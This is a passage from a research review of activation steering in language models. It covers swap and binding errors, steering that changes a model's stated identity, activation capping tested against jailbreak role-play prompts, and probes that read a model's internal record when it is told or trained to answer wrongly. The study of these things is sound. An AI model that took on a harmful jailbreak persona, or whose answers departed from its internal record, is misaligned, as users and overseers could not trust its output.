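One of Cox and colleagues' examples could be mistaken for a swap error. In a golf tournament, Mya finished below Ada and Mel finished above Ada, and the model has to judge whether it is plausible that Ada finished first. When steered towards "yes", the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote that Mel finished above Ada, "which means Ada finished above Mel", and concluded that Ada had won.

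The model has assigned Mel's position to Ada. Yet it copied the original relation correctly just before reversing it, so the information in the passage was probably still available. The vector may have favoured whatever premise would lead to "yes". It may also have had nothing to do with the mistake, because the steering was at the lowest strength tested, the model's answers involve random sampling, and without steering this model gets only 67.6% of such questions right.

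The errors in this group of studies compare with lost binding as follows:

| Effect of steering | Example | Kind of error | Could it pass for lost binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invents facts about an unknown name | Wilson Brown's birth date | fabrication | only if the test does not separate fabrications from swaps |
| Declines to answer | LeBron James's birthplace | no answer | yes, if the test counts every missing answer as an error |
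| Prefers memory | Antarctica, when the passage names the Americas | remembered fact | yes, if the test measures only accuracy |
| Prefers anything in the passage | Dublin, from an unrelated sentence | swap error, if Dublin belongs to another entity | yes |
| Invents a premise | Messi as a basketball player | fabrication | no |
| Reverses a premise | Ada above Mel | swap error | yes |
| Ignores its own premises | limes not the cheapest | wrong conclusion | yes, if the test looks only at the final answer |

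None of the studies counts swap errors, and only the golf example shows one. Still, the two effects that can produce swap errors should leave a different pattern of errors than a damaged record would. A model that has become too willing to use the passage should go wrong mainly when the passage gives no attribute for the entity in question, because when the passage does give one, the intact record still favours the right answer. Damage to binding would cause errors in both cases.

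Whether the model reverses a premise should likewise depend on the answer the vector favours. If the premises put Mel ahead of Ada, steering towards "yes" might make the model reverse them to support the statement "Ada finished first". The same steering should not reverse them when the statement is "Mel finished first", because they already support "yes". If steering had instead disrupted the binding of names to finishing positions, the model would make the mistake with either statement.

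## Steering that changes who the model says it is

Steering can also change what a model says about itself. Here the entity is the model, and its attributes are its name, maker and role. With one vector added, Qwen 3 32B introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over ten years of experience. The vector may have broken the binding between the model and its attributes, or the model may have started to play someone else while its bindings stayed intact.

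### A direction made from 275 characters

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the direction along which activations change when a model plays a character. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from reviewer and consultant to ghost and leviathan. For each role, the model answered 240 questions under five different instructions to play it, and another model judged whether it had stayed in the role. The researchers averaged the middle-layer activations over the successful answers to get a vector for the role. They also recorded the models answering as their normal selves, a character the researchers call the Assistant.

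The role vectors varied most along one direction, which ordered the roles almost identically in all three models. Reviewers and consultants were at one end and bards and ghosts at the other, with the normal Assistant close to the extreme of the first end. Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis as a difference of means:

v = (mean activation as the Assistant) − (mean of the vectors for fully played roles)

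Subtracting v steers the model away from the Assistant.

### Invented names and birthplaces

To test how steering changes what a model says it is, the researchers chose 50 roles near the Assistant end, such as lawyer and debugger. Unsteered models usually play these roles while still identifying as an AI. Each prompt assigned a role and asked one of five questions, such as "What is your name?" The researchers added the steering vector at every token in a middle layer.

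| Model and assigned role | Question | Unsteered | Steered away from the Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, debugger | name | Qwen, from Tongyi Lab | Alex Carter, a software developer |
| Qwen, economist | origin | developed by Tongyi Lab | born in São Paulo |
| Gemma, judge | identity | Judge LawBot, an AI | "Judgement", not flesh and blood |
| Llama, planner | name | Ethan Thompson, a strategic planner | Ka'zion |

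All three models took on a new identity more often when steered this way, though Lu and colleagues show the rates only in a graph. Llama was the most likely to take on another identity, with human and nonhuman ones about equally common. Qwen was the most likely to take on a human identity, while Gemma more often took nonhuman names. Under extreme steering, Llama and Gemma wrote mystical, theatrical prose.

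Llama called itself Ethan Thompson without a steering vector, so an invented name alone is not evidence that steering had an effect. All these questions followed an instruction to play a role, so the results do not show how often steering alone would change the name a model gives.

In most of the printed examples, the steered model keeps the role given in the prompt. Alex Carter is still a debugger, and the economist from São Paulo still talks about markets. The name and developer that the model replaces, "Qwen" and "Tongyi Lab", come from training. In the terms used for the landmarks, "Alex Carter" is a fabrication, and none of the printed answers is a swap error.

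### Keeping the model near the Assistant

Models also drift away from the Assistant persona without steering. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, Lu and colleagues found strong drift when users discussed emotional problems or the nature of AI, and little when they asked for help with code. *ContextEcho* (2026) reports drift in much longer coding sessions, across 23 models from ten organisations, so drift may just take longer to appear when users ask for help with code.

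To limit drift, Lu and colleagues use a method they call activation capping. With v scaled to length one, the edited activation is

h' = h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

The term h·v measures how far the activation lies towards the Assistant, and τ is the lowest value allowed. When h·v is below τ, the formula adds just enough of v to bring it up to τ; otherwise the second term is zero and the activation stays the same. The researchers set τ from the range of values in 912,000 recorded answers, and capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

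They tested this on 1,100 jailbreak prompts that tell the model to play a harmful character. Capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, arithmetic word problems and emotional intelligence. The true loss may be slightly larger, because the researchers chose the layers and threshold using these same benchmarks. The word-problem result is weak evidence that capping preserves binding, since vectors added at every token ruined accuracy on such problems in Bao and colleagues' study. But none of the four benchmarks tests whether the model keeps track of which person in a conversation is which.

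Capping does not always stop the role-play either. When a prompt cast Qwen as an insider-trading broker, the capped model still accepted the role but refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives.

### One feature at a time

The Assistant Axis averages over hundreds of roles. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to split the Assistant into separate features and steered with one feature at a time. Their main model, Gemma 3 4B, is far smaller than the three models above.

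The researchers tested each feature on 12 prompts. Four asked the Assistant about itself, four assigned it a character (such as Lyra, an elven archivist), and four asked for a story. The researchers sampled three outputs per prompt in each of the two steering directions, for a total of 72 per feature. Only 12 outputs per direction concern the Assistant's own identity. The researchers also steered at twice the feature's highest value in their data, and Che and Li's results suggest that such values can produce effects the feature doesn't have in normal use.

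Asked for its name, the steered model gave answers like these:

| Feature | Answer to "What is your name?" |
|---|---|
| comments on the task instead of doing it | "I'm unable to provide a name" |
| childlike tone | "I'm called Gemini" |
| invites questions | "call me feel free to ask" |
| Gemma's identity as a language model, suppressed | suggests "Slightly" |

These are single outputs, so we can't use them to estimate how often the model gives a wrong name. The last two look more like stray words where a name belongs than like a new character. "Gemini" is the name of another Google model, but the prompt never mentions that model, so this is not a swap within the context.

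The feature behind the first answer also disrupted role-play. The model began to explain how one should understand Lyra's personality instead of speaking as Lyra. This happened even when the model had already replied once as Lyra, but only if the vector was present during at least part of a later user message. The feature may therefore affect how the model processes a request more than what it has stored about the character.

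Steering with the feature for Gemma's identity apparently adds related vocabulary to whoever is speaking, much as Turner and colleagues' wedding vector added wedding words. When Danilov and colleagues strengthened the feature, Lyra described herself as an "assistant" in a library "trained on the knowledge of countless entities". This result looks much more like a swap error, because Lyra seems to have received Gemma's attributes. But in a swap, Gemma should also have lost its own, and under the same steering the Assistant still called itself Gemma, a large language model.

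Gemma and Lyra may blend easily because they already share many features. Without steering, the same identity feature was active in 11% to 68% of replies by four other characters, including a janitor and a dog. A feature that makes the model comfort the user was active in at least 99.5% of replies by the Assistant and by each character. Such features were almost entirely absent from people in stories the model wrote. Danilov and colleagues conclude that a played character keeps a core of the Assistant and adds to it. If so, Gemma and Lyra are not separate entities for the model the way Alice and Bob are.

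Random vectors never brought out the Assistant in this way, and the general pattern held in Llama 3.1 8B. The study therefore provides stronger evidence for its account of how the characters are built than for any claim about how often steering changes a name.

### Models that correct themselves mid-answer

A model that detected errors in its account of itself, or of anything else, could warn the user. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) found something close to this in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate probabilities while adding a vector for body positions. The model started to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant answer, even though the vector was still being added.

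They tested five models on 38 requests for explanations, steering each model with vectors unrelated to the request. For each vector, they aimed for a strength at which first attempts would average 30 out of 100 for relevance. A judge model then counted how often answers explicitly started again and how often the last attempt was better than the first.

| Model | Steered answers | Started again | Started again and improved |
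|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4,877 | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,512 | at most 1.2% | below 1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 4,914 | at most 1.2% | below 1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4,668 | at most 1.2% | below 1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 4,948 | 0.1% | at most 0.1% |

Vectors made from Wikipedia articles gave a similar rate of successful corrections (3.6% of 278 answers) in the largest model. The behaviour therefore doesn't depend on sparse autoencoder features. The models also differ in architecture and training, so size may not explain the gap between them.

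No model restarted in any of the 7,892 answers given without steering, so on these prompts a restart almost certainly means that something is wrong. The absence of a restart is very weak evidence that an answer is sound. Llama 3.3 70B did not restart in about 93% of its steered answers, although its first attempts averaged only 26 out of 100. Telling the model to stop if it noticed itself going off-topic raised the restart rate to 31.7%, but it still did not restart in most cases.

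The bigger problem for detecting binding errors is that the visible text alone can trigger a restart, even if the model does not detect the steering vector. McKenzie and colleagues took the off-topic openings of steered answers and gave them to the same model without steering, as if it had written them. It restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model on the same requests. A swap error such as "Bob lives in France" would contain little that could trigger a restart.

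The researchers also left out the more abstract features because models struggle to recognise steering with them as abnormal. A change of character is probably abstract in this sense. Models trained to reason at length often write "wait" even without steering, so a restart would be weaker evidence of steering in those models. Self-correction could sometimes reveal a gross loss of topic, but it is a poor way to detect swap errors or a changed identity.

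### A new character or a broken record

*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) distinguishes what a model attributes to itself from what its "I" refers to. If binding breaks, "I" still refers to the same entity but the attributes are wrong, whereas if the model plays a new character, "I" refers to someone else, whose attributes may be consistent.

The second description fits the Assistant Axis better. Alex Carter's name, job and experience belong together and suit the role in the prompt. The axis also affects base models, which have not been trained as an Assistant. When Lu and colleagues steered two base models towards the Assistant end, the models more often completed sentences such as "My job is to" with descriptions of helpful professions like therapist or consultant. The direction therefore seems to distinguish kinds of speaker even in models with no trained "Qwen" identity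 to lose.

A model's account of itself also changes easily without activation steering. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash both answered Claude 2.0 when asked which version of Claude they were. In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) asked eight models questions without the chat template, the formatting that marks whose turn it is. The share of answers with a disclaimer such as "I'm just an AI" fell from 53% to 36%, and the share claiming feelings or experiences rose from 1% to 15%.

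Adding a vector for disclaimers had the opposite effect. With the template in place, the share of responses with a disclaimer rose from 40% to 70% in Qwen 2.5 7B, from 52% to 70% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 75% to 90% in Gemma 2 9B. Subtracting the vector lowered the share in all three models. But in Qwen it fell by only 10 percentage points, while a random vector of the same length lowered it by 25, so the drop in Qwen is weak evidence of an effect specific to the disclaimer vector.

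Drift is also reversible. In *ContextEcho*, a one-time anchor largely restored the Assistant's manner. In Lu and colleagues' insider-trading conversation, ordinary requests for explanations brought Qwen back towards the Assistant without capping. Both results suggest that the models had not lost the information about their usual identity.

Still, neither steering study asked about other people in the context, which is the obvious way to tell the two explanations apart. Suppose the instructions say that the assistant is called Mira, and the user then mentions Alice, a nurse, and Bob, a pilot. The explanations predict different answers under steering:

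| Question | New character, record intact | Damaged binding |
|---|---|---|
| What is your name? | an invented name, such as Alex Carter | Alice or Bob |
| What is Bob's job? | pilot | nurse |
| What name do the instructions give the assistant? | Mira | Alice or Bob |

The last question is the most useful because it tests for the same fact as the first without requiring the model to speak as itself. If a model calls itself Alex Carter but reports that the name in the instructions is "Mira", it has kept the binding but isn't using it when it names itself.

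Bogdan and Lindsey found no sign that models store facts about themselves separately. If models did, correct answers about Bob would be weaker evidence. When the user or the assistant described itself, their probes found those traits in the same places as traits of third parties, and about as accurately. They also saw no special treatment of self-descriptions in Llama 3.3 70B, one of the models Lu and colleagues steered. Damage to the general mechanism should therefore affect Bob as well as the model. A vector that acts mainly at words such as "you" and "I" could still be an exception.

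Wrong answers about Bob also need careful interpretation, because a character who speaks in riddles may not give a plain answer about anyone's job. If the model called Bob a nurse, that would be much better evidence of damaged binding than a speech about the cosmos. A vector could also change the character and disturb the lookup of Bob's job at the same time.

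## Detecting binding errors by comparing a probe with the output

Since steered models rarely correct themselves, users can't rely on a model to report its own swap errors. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, tried to detect binding errors by comparing the model's answer with what a linear probe recovers from its activations. They also tried to correct the answer by adding a vector when the two disagreed. All the errors they studied arose without steering, on prompts that were hard for most of the models.

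### Eight pairs, a block of random tokens and one question

Each prompt lists eight pairs of an entity (a noun) and its attribute (an action word), for example "kettle: polish". The list is followed by 64 tokens drawn at random from the model's vocabulary and then an unfinished sentence, such as "The task for kettle is:". The pairings change from prompt to prompt, so the model can't complete the sentence using associations it learned in training.

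The model's answer is whichever of 25 action words it scores highest. Guessing among all 25 would be right 4% of the time. The researchers use a stricter baseline of 12.5%, the accuracy of guessing among the eight that appear in the prompt. A probe could reach that level by detecting which words are in the prompt, without any information about how they are paired.

They tested 16 open models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters, three times each with different random draws. Accuracy ranged from 10.9% in Pythia-410M to 97.9% in Qwen2.5-14B. At every layer, they trained a probe to predict the right action word from the residual stream at the last token of the question. Each run used 600 prompts, split equally between training the probes, choosing the best layer and computing the reported results. Choosing the layer on the test prompts would have favoured whichever layer happened to do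 well there and made the probe look better than it was.

### What the probe recovers when the model is wrong

On the prompts a model got wrong, the probe's prediction was correct 32% of the time on average. That is 19.6 percentage points above the baseline, with a 95% interval from 10.1 to 29.6 points. The average covers 14 models. It excludes the two most accurate ones because they made only about 4 and 11 errors per 200 prompts, too few for a reliable figure.

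Overall, the probe missed about two thirds of the errors. It could read 65% of them in OPT-1.3B and 64% in Pythia-1.4B, but only 8% in Pythia-410M, which is below the baseline. The probe tended to read a larger share of errors in models that did better on the task (a rank correlation of 0.63).

A probe whose output doesn't depend on the question could still score above 0.125 on errors. Suppose a model gets every question about the first four pairs wrong and every question about the last four right. A probe that always output the first pair's word would then be right on a quarter of the errors. To rule this out, the researchers kept the list of pairs fixed and asked about each of the eight nouns in turn. A probe that doesn't depend on the question has the same output all eight times and scores exactly 0.125.

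The real probes scored 0.371 above the control on average and beat it in every model except Pythia-410M, 15 of the 16. In Pythia-410M, the probe had also found nothing on errors. The control shows that the probe's answer depends on the noun in the question, but not that this holds for any particular error, because the control includes questions the model answers correctly.

A second implementation, with separate code, gave similar results on eight more models, using four pairs and no random tokens. The probes were right on 47% to 80% of the models' errors, compared with 25% for guessing. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* also reports that a probe recovered the right value on 74% of one Qwen model's errors. The paper gives the chance level as 2%, but the prompt assigns only two values, so guessing between them would score 50%. With a longer gap before the question, the probe scored only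 39%.

When a probe finds the correct answer but the model outputs a wrong one, the model has not necessarily lost information on the way to the output. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) explain why in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*. Imagine a model that must choose between A and B. It always gives A a score of 0, and it gives B a score of −1 when B is right and −2 when A is right. The model always answers A, yet the correct answer can be read from B's score. A probe on the activations would be right on every error, although no information has been lost before the output.

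A test on Pythia-1.4B compared two probes, one trained on the last layer's activations and the other on the scores the model gives to the candidate words. On 193 errors, the activation probe was right 14.0% of the time and the score probe 18.1%, so the activations showed no detectable advantage over the model's own scores. The test was small, and the new wording of its test prompts probably lowered both figures.

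### The signed disagreement score

A confident probe is not by itself a sign that the model's answer is right, because the probe may be confident about a different word. Ravulapalli and colleagues therefore attach a sign to the probe's confidence p:

c = p · (2·[probe = output] − 1)

The square bracket is 1 if the probe and the model give the same word and 0 otherwise, so the score c is either p or −p. For example, if the probe predicts "polish" with a confidence of 0.8, the score is 0.8 · (2 − 1) = 0.8 when the model also answers "polish" and 0.8 · (0 − 1) = −0.8 when it answers "repair". With a confidence of 0.3, the same disagreement would score −0.3. A lower score means the answer is more suspicious.

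They measured how well the score separates right from wrong answers by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table shows how much the signed score gained over three methods that need no probe:

| Method it was compared with | Gain in AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
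| Model's own confidence (lead of its top word over the second) | +0.079 | 0.036 to 0.126 |
| Agreement among 16 sampled answers | +0.065 | 0.016 to 0.117 |
| Entropy of the model's probabilities | +0.025 | −0.025 to 0.078 |

The sign matters, because the probe's confidence without it was no better than the model's own (+0.003, with an interval that includes zero).

Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible words. It is zero when one word has all the probability and highest when all the words are equally likely. The signed score did better than entropy in nine models and worse in seven. The interval in the last row includes zero, so the study doesn't show that the probe does better than entropy. Entropy is also much easier to use, since it requires neither labelled examples nor access to the activations.

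The probe helped most in models where it could read the errors. In Pythia-1.4B, the score detected errors better than the model's confidence did, by 0.269. In Pythia-410M, it did worse by 0.053. In a test on six models, the researchers trained the probe once and then changed the vocabulary, the filler text or the number of pairs. The score still beat confidence after each change in all six models, by an average of 0.100. When they made two changes at once, the score did worse than confidence in one model, OLMoE-1B-7B.

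### Adding a vector towards the probe's answer

The probe's answer also gives a direction in which to push the model. From the training prompts, the researchers computed the mean activation μ for each action word, at a layer where the probe read errors well. At the last token of the question they then changed the residual stream h to

h' = h + α‖h‖ · (μ_probe − μ_output) / ‖μ_probe − μ_output‖

μ_probe corresponds to the word the probe predicts, and μ_output to the word the model was about to output. With α = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the residual stream vector. If the two words are the same, the difference is zero and nothing changes. The method needs correct answers to train the probe, but not at test time.

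These tests used six pairs and 256 filler tokens that resemble code, so guessing scores 0.167. Accuracy rose in all eight models tested, by 0.168 on average (95% interval 0.066 to 0.280):

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Errors repaired | Correct answers lost | Errors repaired by a random vector | Errors repaired when the target is the right word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.323 | 0.752 | 67% | 7% | 8% | 94% |
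| Pythia-6.9B | 0.323 | 0.693 | 65% | 21% | 7% | 88% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.487 | 0.760 | 63% | 11% | 3% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.472 | 29% | 21% | 6% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.320 | 0.415 | 31% | 36% | 5% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 0.247 | 0.287 | 10% | 14% | 2% | 18% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 0.887 | 0.907 | 38% | 3% | 4% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.890 | 0.897 | 52% | 6% | 18% | 100% |

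Random vectors of the same length repaired far fewer errors, so the repairs depend on the vector's direction. The last column shows what the method could achieve with a perfect probe. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the probe limits the method, since the correct target repairs 94% of errors and the probe's target repairs only 31%. In DeepSeek-Coder, even the correct target repairs 18%, so a vector at that layer has little control over the answer.

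The choice of layer and strength also matters. When the second implementation used one fixed layer, the method repaired at most 19% of errors in four small non-Pythia models.

Writing the probe's answer into the prompt just before the question raised DeepSeek-Coder's accuracy by 0.407, though this was on the easier prompts with 64 random tokens. Across six models, the average gain was 0.205, and writing in a wrong pairing lowered accuracy in every run. Only OLMo-2-7B-Instruct did worse with the probe's answer, and it was already right 94% of the time.

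### Correct answers that the vector breaks

The repair lost between 3% and 36% of the answers that had been correct. How much this matters depends on how often the model was right to begin with. If A is the accuracy before the repair, r the share of errors repaired and d the share of correct answers lost, accuracy changes by

(1 − A)·r − A·d

In Qwen2.5-14B, d is only 6%, but A is 0.89. On 400 test prompts, the repair fixed about 23 errors and made about 20 correct answers wrong. Capable models make few binding errors on plain prompts, so this kind of repair won't help much there unless its probe is nearly perfect.

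The loss rates also understate how harmful each push was, because their denominator includes all correct answers, while the vector acted only where the probe disagreed with the model. For Qwen2.5-14B, the two disagreed on about 48 of 400 prompts. About 23 of these were the repaired errors, so at most 25 pushes were on correct answers, and about 20 of those answers became wrong. This is expected, because when the probe disagrees with a correct answer, the vector points to the wrong word.

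Intervening with random vectors of matched length made between 4% and 29% of correct answers wrong. According to the paper, the random vectors were used on "the same trials" and differed only in direction. A random vector matched in length to a zero vector is also zero, so the random vectors presumably acted only where the probe and the model disagreed. If so, they broke a larger share of the correct answers they acted on than these percentages suggest.

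Feng and Steinhardt's random vectors, by contrast, did almost no harm in prompts with two people and two countries. Several differences could explain this. Their model answered almost perfectly before the intervention, so the right answer probably scored well above the alternatives. They also added the vectors at the names and countries, while Ravulapalli and colleagues added theirs at the last token, where the model predicts the next word. And if Ravulapalli and colleagues applied the random vector only when the probe and the output disagreed, they applied it to prompts where the model's answer was probably easy to change.

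Sadeghi and Becker (2026) provide some evidence for the last explanation in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. They found that strong steering with random vectors turned far more uncertain errors than confident ones into "I don't know". The null result with two people therefore doesn't show that a random vector is harmless on harder prompts, and a test on those prompts needs its own random control.

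### Two studies in which steering corrected few errors or none

In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) asked seven models 500 trivia questions and trained probes to tell correct answers from wrong ones. They averaged the activations for each group, took the difference, and added it at one layer just before the answer began. They tried six strengths, in both directions, but no wrong answer became correct in any model.

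The correction rate of exactly zero is odd because it held even when the models sampled their answers at random, which should have made a few wrong answers right by chance. The paper doesn't report how often steering changed the answers at all, so it may have had almost no effect. The detector was also weak, with an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.73, and the model's own confidence was a better detector in all five models with at least 410 million parameters.

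Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested four kinds of intervention on a medical task. Qwen 2.5 7B had to spot the urgent cases among 400 descriptions of patients, and it detected 65 of 144. A probe separated urgent from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. The best vector was the mean activation for detected hazards minus the mean for missed ones:

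| Intervention in Qwen 2.5 7B | Missed hazards corrected (of 79) | Detected hazards lost (of 65) |
|---|---|---|
| Best vector, strength 10 | 19 | 4 |
| Best vector, strength 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Random vector, strength 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0 | 0 |

Two features of the study make the gap between probe and output look wider than it probably is. The researchers scored answers by searching for keywords, and a better word list raised the detection rate from 45% to 73%, so about 40 of the 79 hazards counted as missed had been detected. The probe could also score well by recognizing the source of the text. One physician wrote half of the cases, which contain 132 of the hazards, while the other half are real patient messages with only 12. Telling the two kinds of text apart would be enough to reach an AUROC of about 0.83.

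### Why the results differ

The three studies ask very different things of a vector:

| | Ravulapalli and colleagues | Roy and colleagues | Basu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the right answer | the prompt | facts learned in training | a medical judgement about the prompt |
| Possible answers | six listed words | any text | any text, scored as urgent or not |
| What the vector points towards | one word, chosen anew for each prompt | correct answers in general | detected hazards in general |
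| Errors corrected | 10% to 67% | none | up to 24% |

A direction for "correct answers in general" is the same for every question, so it can't contain the answer to any particular one. It can help only if the model was already close to the right answer, and it may fail because the model never learned the fact. In the binding task, the fact is always in the prompt, and the probe supplies a specific target word for the intervention.

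Sadeghi and Becker steered three models with a vector for questions the models cannot answer, and their results fit this explanation. The vector turned many uncertain errors into "I don't know", raising the share of such answers by 18 to 44 percentage points. But it corrected only 3% to 11% of the errors for which the model gave the right answer in at least one of five further attempts, about as many as a random vector (6% to 9%).

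They also found that the best direction for a probe is usually not the best one for steering, where the difference of means tends to work better. This can't explain the disagreement, because Ravulapalli and colleagues and both studies with negative results all steered with a difference of means.

One fixed direction can be enough when there are only two possible answers. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied calculations in which a model writes a minus where a plus belongs, or the reverse. Subtracting a "minus" direction changed between 4% and 93% of the wrong minus signs, depending on the model and the task, while a random vector changed 1 of 923. In Llama 3.3 70B, however, subtracting the "minus" direction also changed 131 of 138 correct minus signs in one task, so correcting errors this way would require a detector to decide when to apply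 it. Like DeepSeek-Coder, Phi-4 barely reacted, although the researchers had located the relevant layers as clearly as in the other models.

Other studies suggest the same. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025), which also uses listed options, reports higher accuracy from aligning a model's choice with what probes recover. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026), which examines errors in multi-step reasoning, one intervention on flagged solutions corrected 26 of 90 errors but made 14 correct solutions wrong. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found only modest gains from steering, and accuracy fell when the researchers asked the model to revise answers a probe had flagged.

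The positive and negative results are therefore compatible. Steering can correct a detected error when the detector also identifies the right answer among a few options and the chosen layer still influences the choice enough. Nobody has tried the binding repair on the trivia or medical tasks, so this explanation is untested.

### Changed bindings and steered models

The method works much less well when the text changes a binding. On Pythia-1.4B's errors, the probe did little better than guessing in two variants of the task, one where a later instruction overwrites a pair and one where a pair applies only in one part of the prompt. In the follow-up study, probes on the boxes task recovered a box's originally stated contents with an accuracy of 0.54 to 0.87, but its current contents with at most 0.29. This agrees with the earlier evidence that models keep the original record and work out changes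 only when queried. A probe trained on unchanged pairs might therefore flag a correct, updated answer as an error, and the repair would push the model back to the outdated one.

The task is also synthetic, and every answer is a single token from a known list. The method would need a different probe for a question such as "What do we know about Bob?", which can have many correct answers of different lengths.

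The main limit for steering is that the errors came from unmodified models. The probe reads the last token of the question, where the model has probably already looked up the attribute. If a steering vector swapped the tags of France and Thailand in the passage, as Feng and Steinhardt's vectors did, the model would retrieve France for Bob, and the probe would presumably find France too. Because the two agreed, the signed score would rate the swap error as a confident correct answer. The score should work better when steering disturbs the choice of word after the lookup. A propositional probe looks at an earlier step, since it reads bindings from the passage.

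Steering could also cause false alarms. A linear probe gives each word i a score w_i·h + b_i. If a vector a is present in the activations it reads, the score becomes

w_i·(h + a) + b_i = (w_i·h + b_i) + w_i·a

The last term is the same for every question, so the probe would favour the same few words each time, even if the binding were intact. Ravulapalli and Chadha observed a related problem when further training on code changed a model's weights. The accuracy of a probe trained on the original model fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the accuracy of a probe retrained at each stage fell only to 0.792. Retraining the probe on steered activations would remove the constant shift, but the probe could also learn to correct for the damage it is meant to detect.

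## How to test a steering vector for binding damage

The signed disagreement score relies on a probe at the end of the question, so it would miss a steering vector that swapped the tags in the passage. A test for binding damage has to check both the model's answers and what its activations encode about each entity. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) introduces probes that turn the activations at a passage into statements such as "lives(Bob, Thailand)".

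### How propositional probes work

The passages describe two people, each with a country, an occupation and a favourite food, which makes six statements. The model is Tulu-2-13B, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. The method has three steps:

1. A linear probe for each category (names, countries, occupations, foods) checks every token and reports either a value, such as "Thailand", or nothing.
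2. For each attribute found, the method calculates how well its binding information matches that of each name.
3. It assigns the attribute to the name with the best match.

The match is a similarity score in the binding subspace:

similarity(n, t) = nᵀ U S² Uᵀ t

Here n and t are the activations at the name and the attribute, U holds the directions that carry binding, and S gives each direction's weight. To find these directions, Feng and colleagues erased the binding by moving both people's tags to the midpoint between them, which reduced the model's answers to guesses. They then calculated which pairs of small changes, one at the names and one at the attributes, would make the right answers more likely. The 50 strongest of the 5,120 directions were enough to swap two people's countries, even in passages about three people. Random subspaces could not do this without also changing the content.

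The table compares the probes with asking the model about each person. "All correct" is the share of passages with all six statements right and nothing added. "Overlap" is the number of statements that are both reported and true, divided by the number that are reported, true, or both.

| Passage | All correct, asking | All correct, probes | Overlap, asking | Overlap, probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
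| Fixed template | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Short story | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Story in Spanish | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Template, told to answer the opposite | 0.07 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Short story, told to answer the opposite | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Story in Spanish, model trained to answer wrongly | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.68 |

The probes were trained only on the template, and much of the drop on stories comes from failing to recognise attributes. On the English stories, the four category probes found the right set of values in 85% to 99% of passages. If their errors were independent, all four would be right in about 68% of passages, and the pairing step would then account for the smaller remaining loss, from 68% to 55%.

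The last three rows matter most for steering. When an instruction or harmful training made the model answer wrongly, its record of the passage remained mostly readable. In a test of gender stereotypes, the probes were less biased than the model's answers but still biased, so the stereotypes seem to have affected the record too. Dai and colleagues later applied their grid to a similar task in which the passage makes a CEO female, and they report that it captures the binding in the text. Neither study tested the probes on a steered model.

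### What steering would do to the probes

Suppose a steering vector a is present at every token the probes read. The similarity between a name and an attribute then becomes

similarity(n, t) + similarity(n, a) + similarity(a, t) + similarity(a, a)

The last two terms are the same for every name, so they don't affect which name scores highest. But similarity(n, a) favours the same name for every attribute. So the probes could assign both countries to Alice even though the model's record is intact.

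Requiring each person to get exactly one country cancels this bias, because the total for either pairing includes similarity(Alice, a) + similarity(Bob, a). Feng and colleagues tried the same constraint because their probes often erred by assigning both countries to one person in passages that introduce Alice and Bob and then give Bob's country before Alice's. The constraint raised accuracy on these passages from 44% to 76%.

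The similarity score uses layer 15 of 40, so a vector added at a later layer cannot affect it. Feng and colleagues think the model retrieves Bob's tag at around layer 15 and uses it to find his country at around layer 30. A vector added at layer 20 could therefore disrupt the search for the country without changing the probes' pairing. The score also does poorly at distinguishing the second person mentioned from the third in passages about three people, so for now the probes are suitable only for passages about two people.

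### Scoring wrong answers by their source

For longer lists, a test has to rely on the model's answers, and the benchmark by Xu and colleagues shows how to score them. Each photograph comes with the position and colour of every item in a group, so a program can check whether a wrong answer belongs to another item. The benchmark reports three rates:

misbinding rate = swap errors / all questions

share of errors = swap errors / wrong answers

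neighbour share = swap errors from an adjacent item / swap errors

The misbinding rate across 9,580 questions averaged 19.84% for five open models and 7.55% for two commercial ones. LLaVA-1.5 had the highest rate, 34.01%, and swaps made up three quarters of its errors. The neighbour share was between 77% and 85% in all seven models.

That last figure is partly due to chance. Most groups have only three items, so with the benchmark's mix of group sizes, a wrong item chosen at random would be a neighbour about 60% of the time. The models still favour neighbours more than chance would predict.

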